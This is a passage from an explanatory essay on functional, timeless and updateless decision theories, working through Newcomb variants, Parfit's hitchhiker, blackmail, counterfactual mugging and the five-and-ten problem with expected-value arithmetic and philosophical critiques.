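- *G* is a graph of what depends on what in that model, by logic as well as by causation.
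- *x* is what the agent has observed.
- *V* is the value of the outcome to the agent, and *E* is the expected value, worked out with *P*.
- *do* is the same operation of intervening on a variable that CDT uses.

The definition isn't circular, even though FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides. On the left it stands for the act the agent chooses. On the right it names a node in the agent's model, and the agent can use that name before it knows the value, just as it can have a node for 6288 + 1048 before doing the addition. The name refers to P and G, so the model must also contain a description of itself. This is possible because of a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938, which shows how to construct data that include an accurate representation of themselves.

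In the same notation, CDT's rule is argmax over a of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x), where ACT is the agent's physical act and OBS is its observation. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of the function that produces the act, rather than on the act itself. The two theories also handle observations differently. A CDT agent conditions on its observation, which rules out every world in which it would have seen something else. An FDT agent treats x as the input to its decision function instead of conditioning on it, so a different observation means intervening on a different node.

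In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent has nothing relevant to observe, so only the first difference matters. The forecast changes with the function's output, so the agent values its options as an EDT agent does and takes one box. It still leaves the other $1,000 once it is nearly certain that it will one-box, and therefore that the opaque box is full. Two-boxing would require the function to have a different output, and in the world the agent imagines for that output, the opaque box is probably empty.

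In XOR blackmail, an EDT agent pays and an FDT agent refuses. A CDT agent also refuses, but for a different reason. Asked what would have happened if it had paid, the CDT agent would say that it would still have received the letter and the infallible predictor would have made a mistake. The FDT agent would say that there would have been no letter, but the house would still have had termites.

### A million dollars in plain sight

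The second difference matters most in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*. The agent walks in and sees that both boxes are full.

A CDT agent compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. An EDT agent does the same, because it has already seen the money, so taking both boxes is only evidence that the predictor made a mistake, not that the large box is empty. A competent predictor expects both agents to take both boxes, so they nearly always find the large box empty.

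An FDT agent intervenes on what its function outputs for the input "full". Let q be the probability that it would take both boxes if it saw the large one empty. If the output for "full" is one-boxing, the predictor fills the box with probability 0.99 and the agent gets the million. Otherwise the agent sees an empty box, and gets $1,000 if it then takes both:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

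If the output for "full" is two-boxing, the predictor fills the box only by mistake:

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the second total.) One-boxing is worth far more whatever q is. The agent should set q to 1, because the predictor fills the box according to what the agent would do on seeing it full, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 when the box is empty. One-boxing is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing is worth $11,000.

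Strangely, an agent looking at a million dollars evaluates two-boxing by imagining that it would probably have seen an empty box. It reasons that the predictor has modelled the calculation it is now doing, which is the one it does on seeing a full box. If that calculation ended in two-boxing, the predictor would probably have left the box empty, and the agent would be doing the calculation for an empty box instead. If the agent conditioned on seeing the full box, it would rule out this possibility, and two-boxing would win by $1,000.

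In a critique of FDT, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the rational choice here is to take both boxes, because doing so guarantees an extra $1,000. He accepts that almost everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars and that most people who take both get $1,000, but he still considers those who take both to be the rational ones.

### The hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing by comparing it with a problem from Derek Parfit in which the same behaviour seems sensible. A driver offers an agent dying in the desert a lift into the city, but only if the agent promises to withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, should the agent pay?

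CDT and EDT agents wouldn't pay once they reached the city, because they would have nothing to gain by then. If they can foresee this, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them to die. The case has the same structure as the transparent boxes. The lift is like the million, arriving in the city is like seeing the full box, and paying the driver is like leaving the $1,000 behind.

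The expected values also match those for the transparent boxes with q at zero. Suppose survival is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and the $1,000 is worth nothing to an agent left in the desert. A disposition to pay is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and a disposition to refuse is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010.

Many people would nonetheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing misleads them. Newcomb's problem is told with a focus on the money left in the box, and the hitchhiker's with a focus on death in the desert. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. But a two-boxer can reply that if gratitude is what makes paying seem right, the hitchhiker case doesn't support one-boxing, where there is nobody to be grateful to. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*,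 an online explainer, avoids this reply by making the driver entirely selfish and the passenger indifferent to keeping promises as such. Without those motives, paying may look less obviously right, and the main argument left for it is that agents who wouldn't pay nearly always die.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to one-boxing if they knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the large box was full. An FDT agent needs neither the commitment nor the blindfold, because it already acts as it would have bound itself to act. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to bind itself beforehand and then want to be free when it has to choose. They hold that wishing one had made a commitment is no reason to act as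 if one had.

### Refusing a blackmailer

In a problem called mechanical blackmail, FDT's advice can leave an agent much worse off than the alternative would. A blackmailer has information that would ruin both herself and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. When the program starts, it sends the victim a letter.

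An agent who has received the letter can pay and lose $1,000 or refuse and lose $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agents pay, which makes it safe to blackmail them. An FDT agent considers the result of each output its function could give for the input "letter". If the output is "pay", the blackmailer starts the program and the agent loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", a perfect predictor never starts the program, and the agent loses nothing.

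Now suppose that the blackmailer sometimes wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay, with probability e. The expected losses are

Pay: $1,000

Refuse: e × $1,000,000

Refusing is better as long as e is below 0.001, or 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average and an FDT agent refuses. At 0.11% it would cost $1,100 and the agent would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which the agent pays, but this must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

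With an error rate of 0.09%, an FDT agent that receives the letter knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake, and that refusing will now cost it $1,000,000 while paying would cost $1,000. It still refuses, because its rule averages over all the cases it might have been in, including the far more common ones in which no letter comes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. Whether someone finds it acceptable depends on whether they think an agent should keep giving weight to cases it knows it isn't in.

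### From TDT to FDT

A TDT agent would also pay the driver, though the theories differ in other cases. According to LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory*, an entry on the forum where Yudkowsky first outlined the theory, a TDT agent updates on its observations before it compares possible outputs. It still pays after updating on being in the city. As Arbital works through the case, the agent sets the output of its computation for the input "city", leaves everything before that output in its model unchanged, and runs the model forward. The driver's prediction depends on that output, so if the output is "refuse", the agent dies in the desert.

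Updating matters when the agent has learned something that doesn't depend on its output, such as how a coin landed. A TDT agent holds this fixed, so it does badly in counterfactual mugging, a problem about a coin toss that has already gone against the agent. LessWrong calls this TDT's fundamental mistake and describes FDT as a general framework that leaves open whether to update.

The formula above doesn't condition on the agent's observation, but it does choose an output only for the observation actually made. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, and they set it aside only to keep the exposition simple. Arbital writes it like this:

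Q(s) = [argmax over π of Σ U(o) × P(Q = π ▷ o)](s)

Q is the agent's decision algorithm, s is its sensory input, and π is a policy. The symbol ▷ marks what would follow if it were a logical fact that Q's output was π. The agent first finds the best policy, then looks up the act it assigns to s. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares can tell, choosing policies instead of acts matters only in problems with several agents.

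According to LessWrong's entry, Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, declined an invitation to co-author the FDT paper. He did so because the paper presents logical dependence as an extension of causation, and he had meant his own theory to be closer to EDT.

### Death on Olympus

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) brought FDT into a leading philosophy journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*. Its main addition to the case against CDT is a problem in which the best act is causally dominated. The details here come from the version that Soares and Levinstein presented at a workshop in 2017. As in the original story, Death has predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000. Anyone who dies on Olympus gets to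 talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501, or $500 after the cost of the climb.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing pays less than either alternative in every column of the table, so a CDT agent never climbs. It goes to Aleppo or stays in Damascus, meets Death there and gets nothing. An FDT agent imagines Death's location changing with its own, concludes that only the outcomes on the diagonal are possible, and climbs, which gets it $500.

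Joyce's method of adjusting beliefs until the options balance can't help the CDT agent here, because no belief about Death's location makes Olympus look best. A causalist would have to defend leaving $500 on the mountain, which may be harder than defending the man's indecision in the original story. But an EDT agent also climbs Olympus, so the case counts against CDT without favouring FDT over EDT.

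### A graph supplied in advance

An FDT agent can't calculate anything until it has G, the graph of what depends on what. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to replace the graph with an operation that updates the agent's beliefs as if a given logical statement were true. They couldn't see how to define this operation for false statements, so they made the graph an input to the theory. In each problem so far, the description makes it fairly clear which arrows to draw, but in other problems FDT's recommendation depends on which graph is chosen.

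One of these is Andy Egan's psychopath button. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she doesn't want to die, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Soares and Levinstein think being a psychopath depends on what one would do in various circumstances, so they draw an arrow from the output of the agent's decision function to her being a psychopath. On this graph, she doesn't press the button.

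They handle a similar problem of Joyce's, the murder lesion, in a different way. The agent has a gun aimed at a despot. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake, so that they tend to shoot and always miss. Shooting and missing is worth −30, shooting and hitting is worth 10, and holding fire is worth 0. Soares and Levinstein can't draw an arrow from the lesion to the output of the decision function, because a lesion can't change what a fixed function yields. They suppose instead that some people are hard-wired to shoot or to hold fire in a fraction y of cases, whatever FDT recommends, and that the lesion affects which way a person is wired. When FDT does control the act, its output tells the agent nothing about the lesion, so shooting is worth

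0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

FDT determines the action only in the remaining cases, so a recommendation to shoot adds 2 × (1 − y) on average, and the agent shoots. Soares and Levinstein grant that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but attribute this to factors the theory can't affect.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention that one could model the psychopath button in this second way too, with psychopathy partly controlling the agent's acts. Pressing the button would then give her no evidence about whether she was a psychopath, and she might press it if she thought psychopaths were rare enough. FDT's formula doesn't determine which graph is right. A CDT agent also needs a graph, but Judea Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Nobody had done the same for logical dependence when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, and they called this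 perhaps the largest open problem in studying their theory.

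## How does updateless decision theory choose, and why does it set observations aside?

An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the response to an observation that is best according to its prior, the probabilities it assigned before the observation. It therefore sometimes gives up money for a reward it already knows it will not get. Wei Dai proposed UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), before Yudkowsky had published a full account of TDT. Dai described the agent's situation in terms of computer programs, and the theory needs no graph of what depends on what.

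### The world as a program

Dai asks readers to imagine being a decision algorithm, S. It receives an input X, a string of bits containing all the agent's memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The physical world is a larger program that calls S at certain points and continues with whatever S returns. If the larger program calls S twice with the same input, it gets the same output.

Newcomb's problem is easy to write as a program of this kind. The program first calls S inside the predictor's model and fills the opaque box if the output is "one box". It then calls S again in the room and hands over the boxes the output names. Both calls return the same output, so the agent returns "one box", as a TDT agent would, without having to work out which call it is answering. The predictor could also run a different program that always gives the same output as S, or one that gives only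 the first bit of S's output. Dai counts the choice's effects through such programs among its *logical consequences*.

The agent usually isn't sure which program the world is, so it keeps a list of candidates and a utility function over how all of them run. It also has to judge how they would run if it returned a given output. Nobody can calculate every consequence of a choice, so Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of answering X with Y as

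EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Each E is one way all the programs might run. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that they would run that way if the agent answered X with Y, and U(E) is how much the agent values that result. The agent returns the Y with the highest total. It never removes the programs in which it would not have received X. Dai left two large problems open: how the mathematical intuition works, and how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

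### Learning without updating

An agent that never rules anything out can still learn, as Dai shows with an example adapted from Yudkowsky. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score for the draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, so confident mistakes lower its score the most. The balls can come out in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and the agent gives them all equal weight.

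Suppose the first ball is red. An agent that updates discards every order that begins with white, and finds that the second ball is red in 4/9 of those that remain. A UDT agent discards nothing. It looks for the best number q to return when its input is "red". The program requests this number only in the half of the orders that begin with red, so q contributes

½ × [4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q)]

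to the average score. This is highest when q is 4/9, the same answer that updating gives. The ½ reflects how often the question comes up, and it makes no difference to the best reply. After two reds the agent says 3/8, and it continues to give the share of red balls among those still in the urn.

The two methods agree here because a forecast made after a red ball affects the outcome only in worlds where the first ball is red. They can disagree if the agent's response to an observation also affects the outcome in worlds where the agent doesn't make that observation, for example because somebody there has predicted the response.

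### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the standard problem of this kind in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). The smaller sums used here come from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). An honest and perfectly accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives it $100 if so. The predictor explains these rules to the agent and tells it that the coin landed heads. Nesov adds that the agent couldn't have bound itself in advance, because it hadn't heard of the game before the toss, and that it will never meet the predictor again.

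Once the agent has seen heads, paying costs it $10 and brings it nothing. But judged by the prior, the two responses are worth

Pay: 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45

Refuse: $0

A UDT agent therefore pays. The predictor does not have to be perfect. If it is right with probability r about payers and refusers alike, paying is worth $50r − $5 and refusing $50 × (1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above 0.55.

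CDT and EDT agents refuse because they consider only what can still happen after heads. A TDT agent knows that the predictor's forecast depends on the same computation as its own answer, but it updates on the coin before it compares outputs. Outputting "pay" would change the forecast after tails, but the agent now gives tails zero probability, so it compares losing $10 with losing nothing and refuses. The coin's result doesn't depend on the agent's output, whereas the rescue by Parfit's driver does. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, however, describes TDT's answer as seemingly undefined. It also reports Yudkowsky's view that an agent should pay if the offer keeps recurring, but then even a CDT agent has a reason to pay, because it may win the next round.

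### One response or a whole policy

Dai's first version of the theory, now known as UDT 1.0, is close to EDT. If o is what the agent has observed and π* is the policy it actually follows, the two rules are:

EDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | A = a, O = o]

UDT 1.0: choose the act a with the highest E[U | π*(o) = a]

The second condition means "I respond to o by doing a", and the agent calculates the expected value from its prior. LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the change as simply dropping the observation. The agent still uses the observation to identify which response it is choosing, but no longer treats it as evidence about the world.

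This alone reverses EDT's recommendation in XOR blackmail. Let t be the homeowner's prior probability of termites, and suppose that in her prior, her willingness to pay is independent of whether she has termites. If she would pay on receiving the letter, she expects to lose t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000. If she would refuse, she expects to lose only t × $1,000,000, so a UDT agent in her place refuses. An EDT agent pays only because it conditions on the letter's arrival.

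UDT 1.0 has a flaw of its own, which Dai found and corrected in 2010. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with two buttons. An experimenter asks the agent to press red or green, erases its memory of what it did, tells it that this is its second try, and asks it to press again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these payoffs throughout. Let q be the probability it gives to its other press being red. Then the options are worth

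Red: q × $5

Green: (1 − q) × $10

Red is better when q is above 2/3. An agent that starts with q above 2/3 presses red both times, which makes its belief true, and gets $5 when it could have had $10. This can happen because "first try" and "second try" are different observations, and UDT 1.0 chooses the response to each separately. If the two tries looked identical, one response would cover both presses, and the agent would choose green.

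UDT 1.1 chooses all the responses together:

UDT 1.1: choose the policy π with the highest E[U | π* = π], then do what π assigns to o

The two buttons allow four policies. Pressing green twice is worth $10, pressing red twice is worth $5, and the mixed policies are worth nothing, so the agent presses green regardless of what it had expected itself to do. The policy version of FDT differs in evaluating policies by intervention instead of conditioning.

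McAllister points out that a UDT 1.1 agent can do all its calculations before it receives any input, and then only has to look up its answers. But the number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of observations. Ten yes-or-no observations have 1,024 possible combinations of results, and with two acts available after each combination, there are 2^1024 policies, a 309-digit number. Demski and colleagues consider it unfeasible to build powerful agents that choose every response in a single computation. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking in each situation while unsure what it would do in others, which is closer to UDT 1.0.

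### Precursors in philosophy

Long before 2009, philosophers asked whether rational people should carry out a plan that no longer benefits them. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier defended *constrained maximisation*. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them, because people who recognise this disposition will be willing to deal with her. Gauthier argued that if a disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it. UDT similarly justifies an act by the policy it belongs to. But the agent that pays after heads gains nothing in the actual world, whereas Gauthier's agent benefits from actual partners.

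Edward McClennen's *resolute choice* (1990) is closer to UDT in this respect. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and follows it, even when a different option would look better later, considered on its own. The more orthodox approach is *sophisticated choice*, in which a person predicts what she will want to do later and plans around it. A commenter on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) points out that a sophisticated chooser would refuse to pay the predictor without breaking any plan, since she would never have planned to pay. This complicates the charge, made in LessWrong's entry, that CDT and EDT are dynamically inconsistent. Their followers may wish they could commit themselves, but they needn't make plans that they later abandon. Resolute choice, however, requires an earlier plan, which Nesov's agent had no opportunity to make.

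Gary Drescher argued in *Good and Real* (2006) that an agent can rationally act for the sake of something its act doesn't cause. He applied this even to the transparent boxes described earlier, where the agent can already see the million dollars. In UDT, too, an agent that sees the million still has a reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn extends the idea of a strategy differently. In *Strategic Rationality*, he argues that a strategy should specify what to do in each decision situation the agent might later be in, including those in which its beliefs or desires have changed. Ulysses, for instance, orders his crew to tie him to the mast because he expects the Sirens to change what he wants. The agent evaluates its possible future selves in advance as superior, inferior or incomparable, and guards against becoming an inferior one. Spohn and Dai both evaluate strategies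 from an earlier point of view, but Spohn counts getting informed as a move to a superior position. On his view, the earlier self should presumably defer to the self that has seen the coin, which is the reverse of what UDT recommends.

The closest precursor is a rule that Christopher Meacham developed in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), in response to a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, ever faster, finishing within two minutes. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking each piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some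 finite number. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that the problem is Eve's inability to bind herself, not standard decision theory.

Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem. Her inability would excuse standard decision theory only if no other theory could help her without it, and he constructs one that can:

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w)

Here s is a strategy that covers every decision problem the agent might face. For each possible world w, ic(w : s) is her initial degree of belief in w on the supposition that she follows s, and iu(w) is the value she initially placed on w. She performs the act that the best strategy selects. Meacham calls this *cohesive decision theory*, and it has causal and evidential versions, depending on how one interprets the supposition. Unlike the theories of Gauthier and McClennen, it doesn't require willpower or an earlier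 plan.

Meacham's theory lacks Dai's idea of the agent as an algorithm whose output other programs can share. Meacham also admits that it has counterintuitive results. For instance, it implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar even though she believes she will probably start drinking there, because it evaluates a strategy as if she will stick to it.

### Why pay for a world that did not happen?

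After heads, the agent knows the coin didn't land tails, so nobody will receive the $100. The $45 is an average over two worlds, and the agent has ruled one of them out. Anyone who gives that average as a reason to pay is already assuming that the ruled-out world should still count. Julian Stastny's *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) compares several ways to justify paying.

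One argument for paying is based on commitment. An agent that thinks about such problems in advance will want to be one that pays, and it may not know which of them it will face. It could therefore resolve always to act as it would have wanted to commit to acting. But, as Stastny points out, this argument gives an agent no reason to pay if it meets the predictor before making such a resolution, which is the case Nesov described.

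The timing of the commitment also matters. Suppose the predictor scans the agent to make a copy and then tosses the coin. According to LessWrong's entry, a CDT agent would commit to paying before the scan, when this could still affect the copy, but not afterwards. An EDT agent would commit at any time until it saw the coin. A defender of paying can answer that people who study decision theory are also thinking ahead, since they haven't yet seen any coin. This is a good reason to adopt a policy of paying, but someone who has seen heads may still ask why she should follow a policy that now only costs her money.

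Another justification is that the agent may care about what happens in other possible worlds. In Dai's theory, the utility function covers the histories of all the programs together, and seeing heads doesn't change it. Dai suggests using the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis as the default: every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. If that is true, the world where the coin landed tails is as real as this one, and someone there gets $100 because the agent pays $10 here. Demski and colleagues compare UDT to a utilitarian who maximises the total welfare of her possible selves.

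This justification works even for an agent that never had a chance to commit itself. It doesn't work for an orthodox CDT agent, whose payment has no causal effect on the other world, or for an agent who cares only about her own life in the world she is in. Dai's utility function can't represent the latter's preference, because it covers what happens in each program but not which program she is in. Whether she should pay then depends on whether it is reasonable to care only about one's own world, which UDT's formula doesn't settle. Stastny adds that it seems nonsensical to care about logically impossible worlds, as an agent would have to if the predictor used a digit of π instead of a coin.

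A further possibility is that the predictor makes its forecasts by simulating the agent. If so, an agent that hears the request for $10 can't tell whether it is the real agent after heads or a simulated one after tails. At even odds, paying is worth

0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45

This is the same figure as before, but now it doesn't depend on a world that the agent has ruled out. As with Neal's argument for taking one box, even a CDT agent can accept this if it cares what the real agent receives. However, Stastny points out that the predictor would be lying when it told the simulated agent the coin had landed heads, although the problem stipulates that it is honest. The predictor could also use a rough simulation that answers differently from the original, or a copy with other goals that doesn't care about the original's reward.

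Contributors to LessWrong have also devised a symmetrical version of the problem. The predictor asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $100 if it would have paid after the opposite result. An agent that always pays gains $90 however the coin lands, and one that always refuses gets nothing, so even an agent that cares only about the actual world does better by being a payer. But an agent that updates can get the $90 too, if it takes its answer after heads as evidence of what it would have answered after tails. The example shows that an agent can be worse off if it ignores how it would have responded to other observations, but not that it should pay when there is no reward in its own world.

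Stastny thinks most of the case for UDT comes from problems about one's own existence. An agent that updates needs a rule for what to infer from its own existence, and for how likely it is to be any one of several copies. Some of these rules, combined with CDT or EDT, lead an agent to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A UDT agent evaluates the policy that all its copies follow, so it never has to ask which copy it is. Stastny leaves open whether a better rule could help the theories that update avoid this problem.

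### Which prior counts?

If the agent is a program, the obvious prior to use is the one its builders gave it. For a person, the choice is less clear. Meacham considers the first degrees of belief the person ever had, but finds this choice arbitrary. He prefers what he calls ur-priors, the degrees of belief she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. A related option is the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation. Some philosophers think there is only one rational ur-prior. If they are wrong, two equally rational people with the same evidence and values could permanently disagree about whether to pay the predictor.

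Several people asked Meacham why an agent should act on her initial beliefs instead of her current ones. He replied that they were assuming that rational action means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs, which is the point in dispute. He thinks a theory like his is justified to the extent that its advice is intuitively correct. This standard gives the theory little support in counterfactual mugging, where many people find it absurd to pay.

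The prior can decide whether a UDT agent pays at all. In the comments on Nesov's post, one reader imagined a second being, "No-mega", that rewards people who would have refused the original predictor. Suppose the reward is $100, and let p be the agent's prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of the original predictor. Then the two policies are worth

Pay: (1 − p) × $45

Refuse: p × $100

Paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. The agent can't lower p by noticing that it has met the original predictor, because it doesn't update on what it sees.

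In ordinary problems like the urn, enough evidence will outweigh a poor prior. It may not when the agent's response to the evidence matters in a world that the evidence rules out. Suppose an agent's builders gave 90% probability to a world W in which a predictor pays $100 to any agent that would burn $10 on seeing proof that W isn't real. By the agent's prior, a policy of burning the money is worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $10 = $89, so when it sees the proof, it burns $10. If its builders had given W a probability of one in a thousand, the same policy would have been worth −$9.89, and the agent would have kept its money. Even conclusive evidence against W doesn't correct for the poor prior, because the agent still evaluates its policies using the original 90%.

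In a comment on Soto's post, Yudkowsky says that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning anything, because it responds to each discovery as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but replies that the past self knew little about the world when it had to decide which discoveries should affect its later actions, and that selves with different priors would decide differently. A 2023 proposal called *open-minded updatelessness* lets the agent revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked, but not when it gets ordinary evidence about which possibility is actual. This wouldn't help the agent that burns its money, because its builders thought of W but gave it far too high a probability.

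## Can an agent work out what depends logically on its choice?

Functional and updateless agents both compare what would follow if their decision procedure gave different outputs. Since the procedure is a fixed function, all but one of these what-ifs are counterpossibles, which suppose something logically impossible. Causal what-ifs don't have this problem. When Sjölander deletes the equation for the act, the other equations don't imply it, so he can set the act differently without contradicting them. By contrast, if someone crosses out 6288 + 1048 = 7336, the other rules of addition still imply it, so any other answer contradicts them.

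In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement. This is called the principle of explosion. If an agent's function in fact returns "one box", then it is true that the opaque box would be empty if the function returned "both boxes", and equally true that it would be full. Yet some counterpossibles, or conditionals with an impossible premise, seem more sensible than others. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the hypothesis that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P equalled NP, much of the internet's encryption would fail. This would still seem right after a proof that P ≠ NP, even though the principle of explosion would make it equally true that the encryption would survive.

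### Technical or fundamental?

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs only a small class of counterpossibles, such as what a predictor would have forecast if the agent's function had a different output. People handle these fairly well, since they sometimes notice that someone is predicting them and take it into account.

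Yudkowsky and Soares also considered having the agent imagine that it used a different function, rather than that its own function gave a different output. This is at least possible, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem has studied the agent's real function. For the forecast to change too, the agent must imagine that everyone who models its real function gets the other function's answer, which is again impossible.

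In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the difficulty goes much deeper. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so when he imagines the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he imagines one with radically different laws, no atoms and nothing of value. Imagining that world doesn't help someone choose between boxes. He argues that until FDT's defenders explain which world they have in mind, nobody can tell what the theory recommends even in its own central examples, so it is a "promissory note" and not yet a decision theory.

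The mathematicians are a weaker precedent than they seem, because they don't know whether the twin prime conjecture is false, whereas an agent that knows its own program may be able to work out what it will do. At most, their example suggests that an agent can compare its outputs while it doesn't know which one it will give. Several attempts to make the theories precise rely on this kind of ignorance, and they go wrong when the agent learns enough to work out its output.

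### Graphs and proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe their two attempts to formalise UDT most fully in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). The first uses a graph with nodes for algorithms, as TDT and FDT do, so somebody has to draw the graph. A description of the world in terms of molecules doesn't mention algorithms, and a copy of the agent might be hard to recognise if someone had disguised it or written it in another programming language.

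Besides finding every exact copy of itself, the agent would need to account for choices that are only partly related to its own. If an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the opponent's node should depend partly on the agent's and partly on chance. It is less clear what to draw for someone who acts on a rough model of the agent, or for an algorithm that correlates with the agent's without referring to it.

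The second attempt does without a graph. It treats the world as a program E() that contains the agent's program A() and returns an outcome. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o, it goes through its actions and checks whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves

A() = a → E() = o

or in words, "if the agent does a, the outcome is o". It takes the first action for which there is a proof.

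Suppose two copies of this agent play a prisoner's dilemma in which exploiting the other player is worth 3, mutual cooperation 2, mutual defection 1, and being exploited 0. The agent first looks for a proof that cooperating yields 3, then for a proof that defecting does. It finds neither, because its copy makes the same choice. Next it looks for a proof that cooperating yields 2, finds one, and cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copy is, because a proof about E() must account for A()'s output wherever A() occurs in the program.

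No computer can settle in general whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical algorithm. More seriously, the definition gives no answer for gambles, where no action provably leads to a particular outcome.

The procedure can also go wrong when everything is certain. Suppose High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1, and someone uses the procedure to find the best action for a program that always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Medium. By explosion, it also proves that if the program returned Medium, the outcome would be 3. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it selects Medium as the best action.

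### Five dollars or ten

An agent can make a similar mistake about itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, though it is hard to see how the proof could exist when the agent gets whichever bill it takes.

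The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a strong enough set of axioms proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. An essay in Inference explains why this is surprising. Everything that sound axioms prove is true, so one might expect them to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every sentence P, but they do so only when they can prove P itself. In the five-and-ten problem, the argument runs as follows:

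1. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".
2. Suppose P is provable. The agent then finds the proof, notes that $5 is more than $0, and takes the $5.
3. This makes the first half of P true. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" sentence with a false first part is true whatever its second part.
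4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's axioms can prove this too, since it only requires following the agent's program.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

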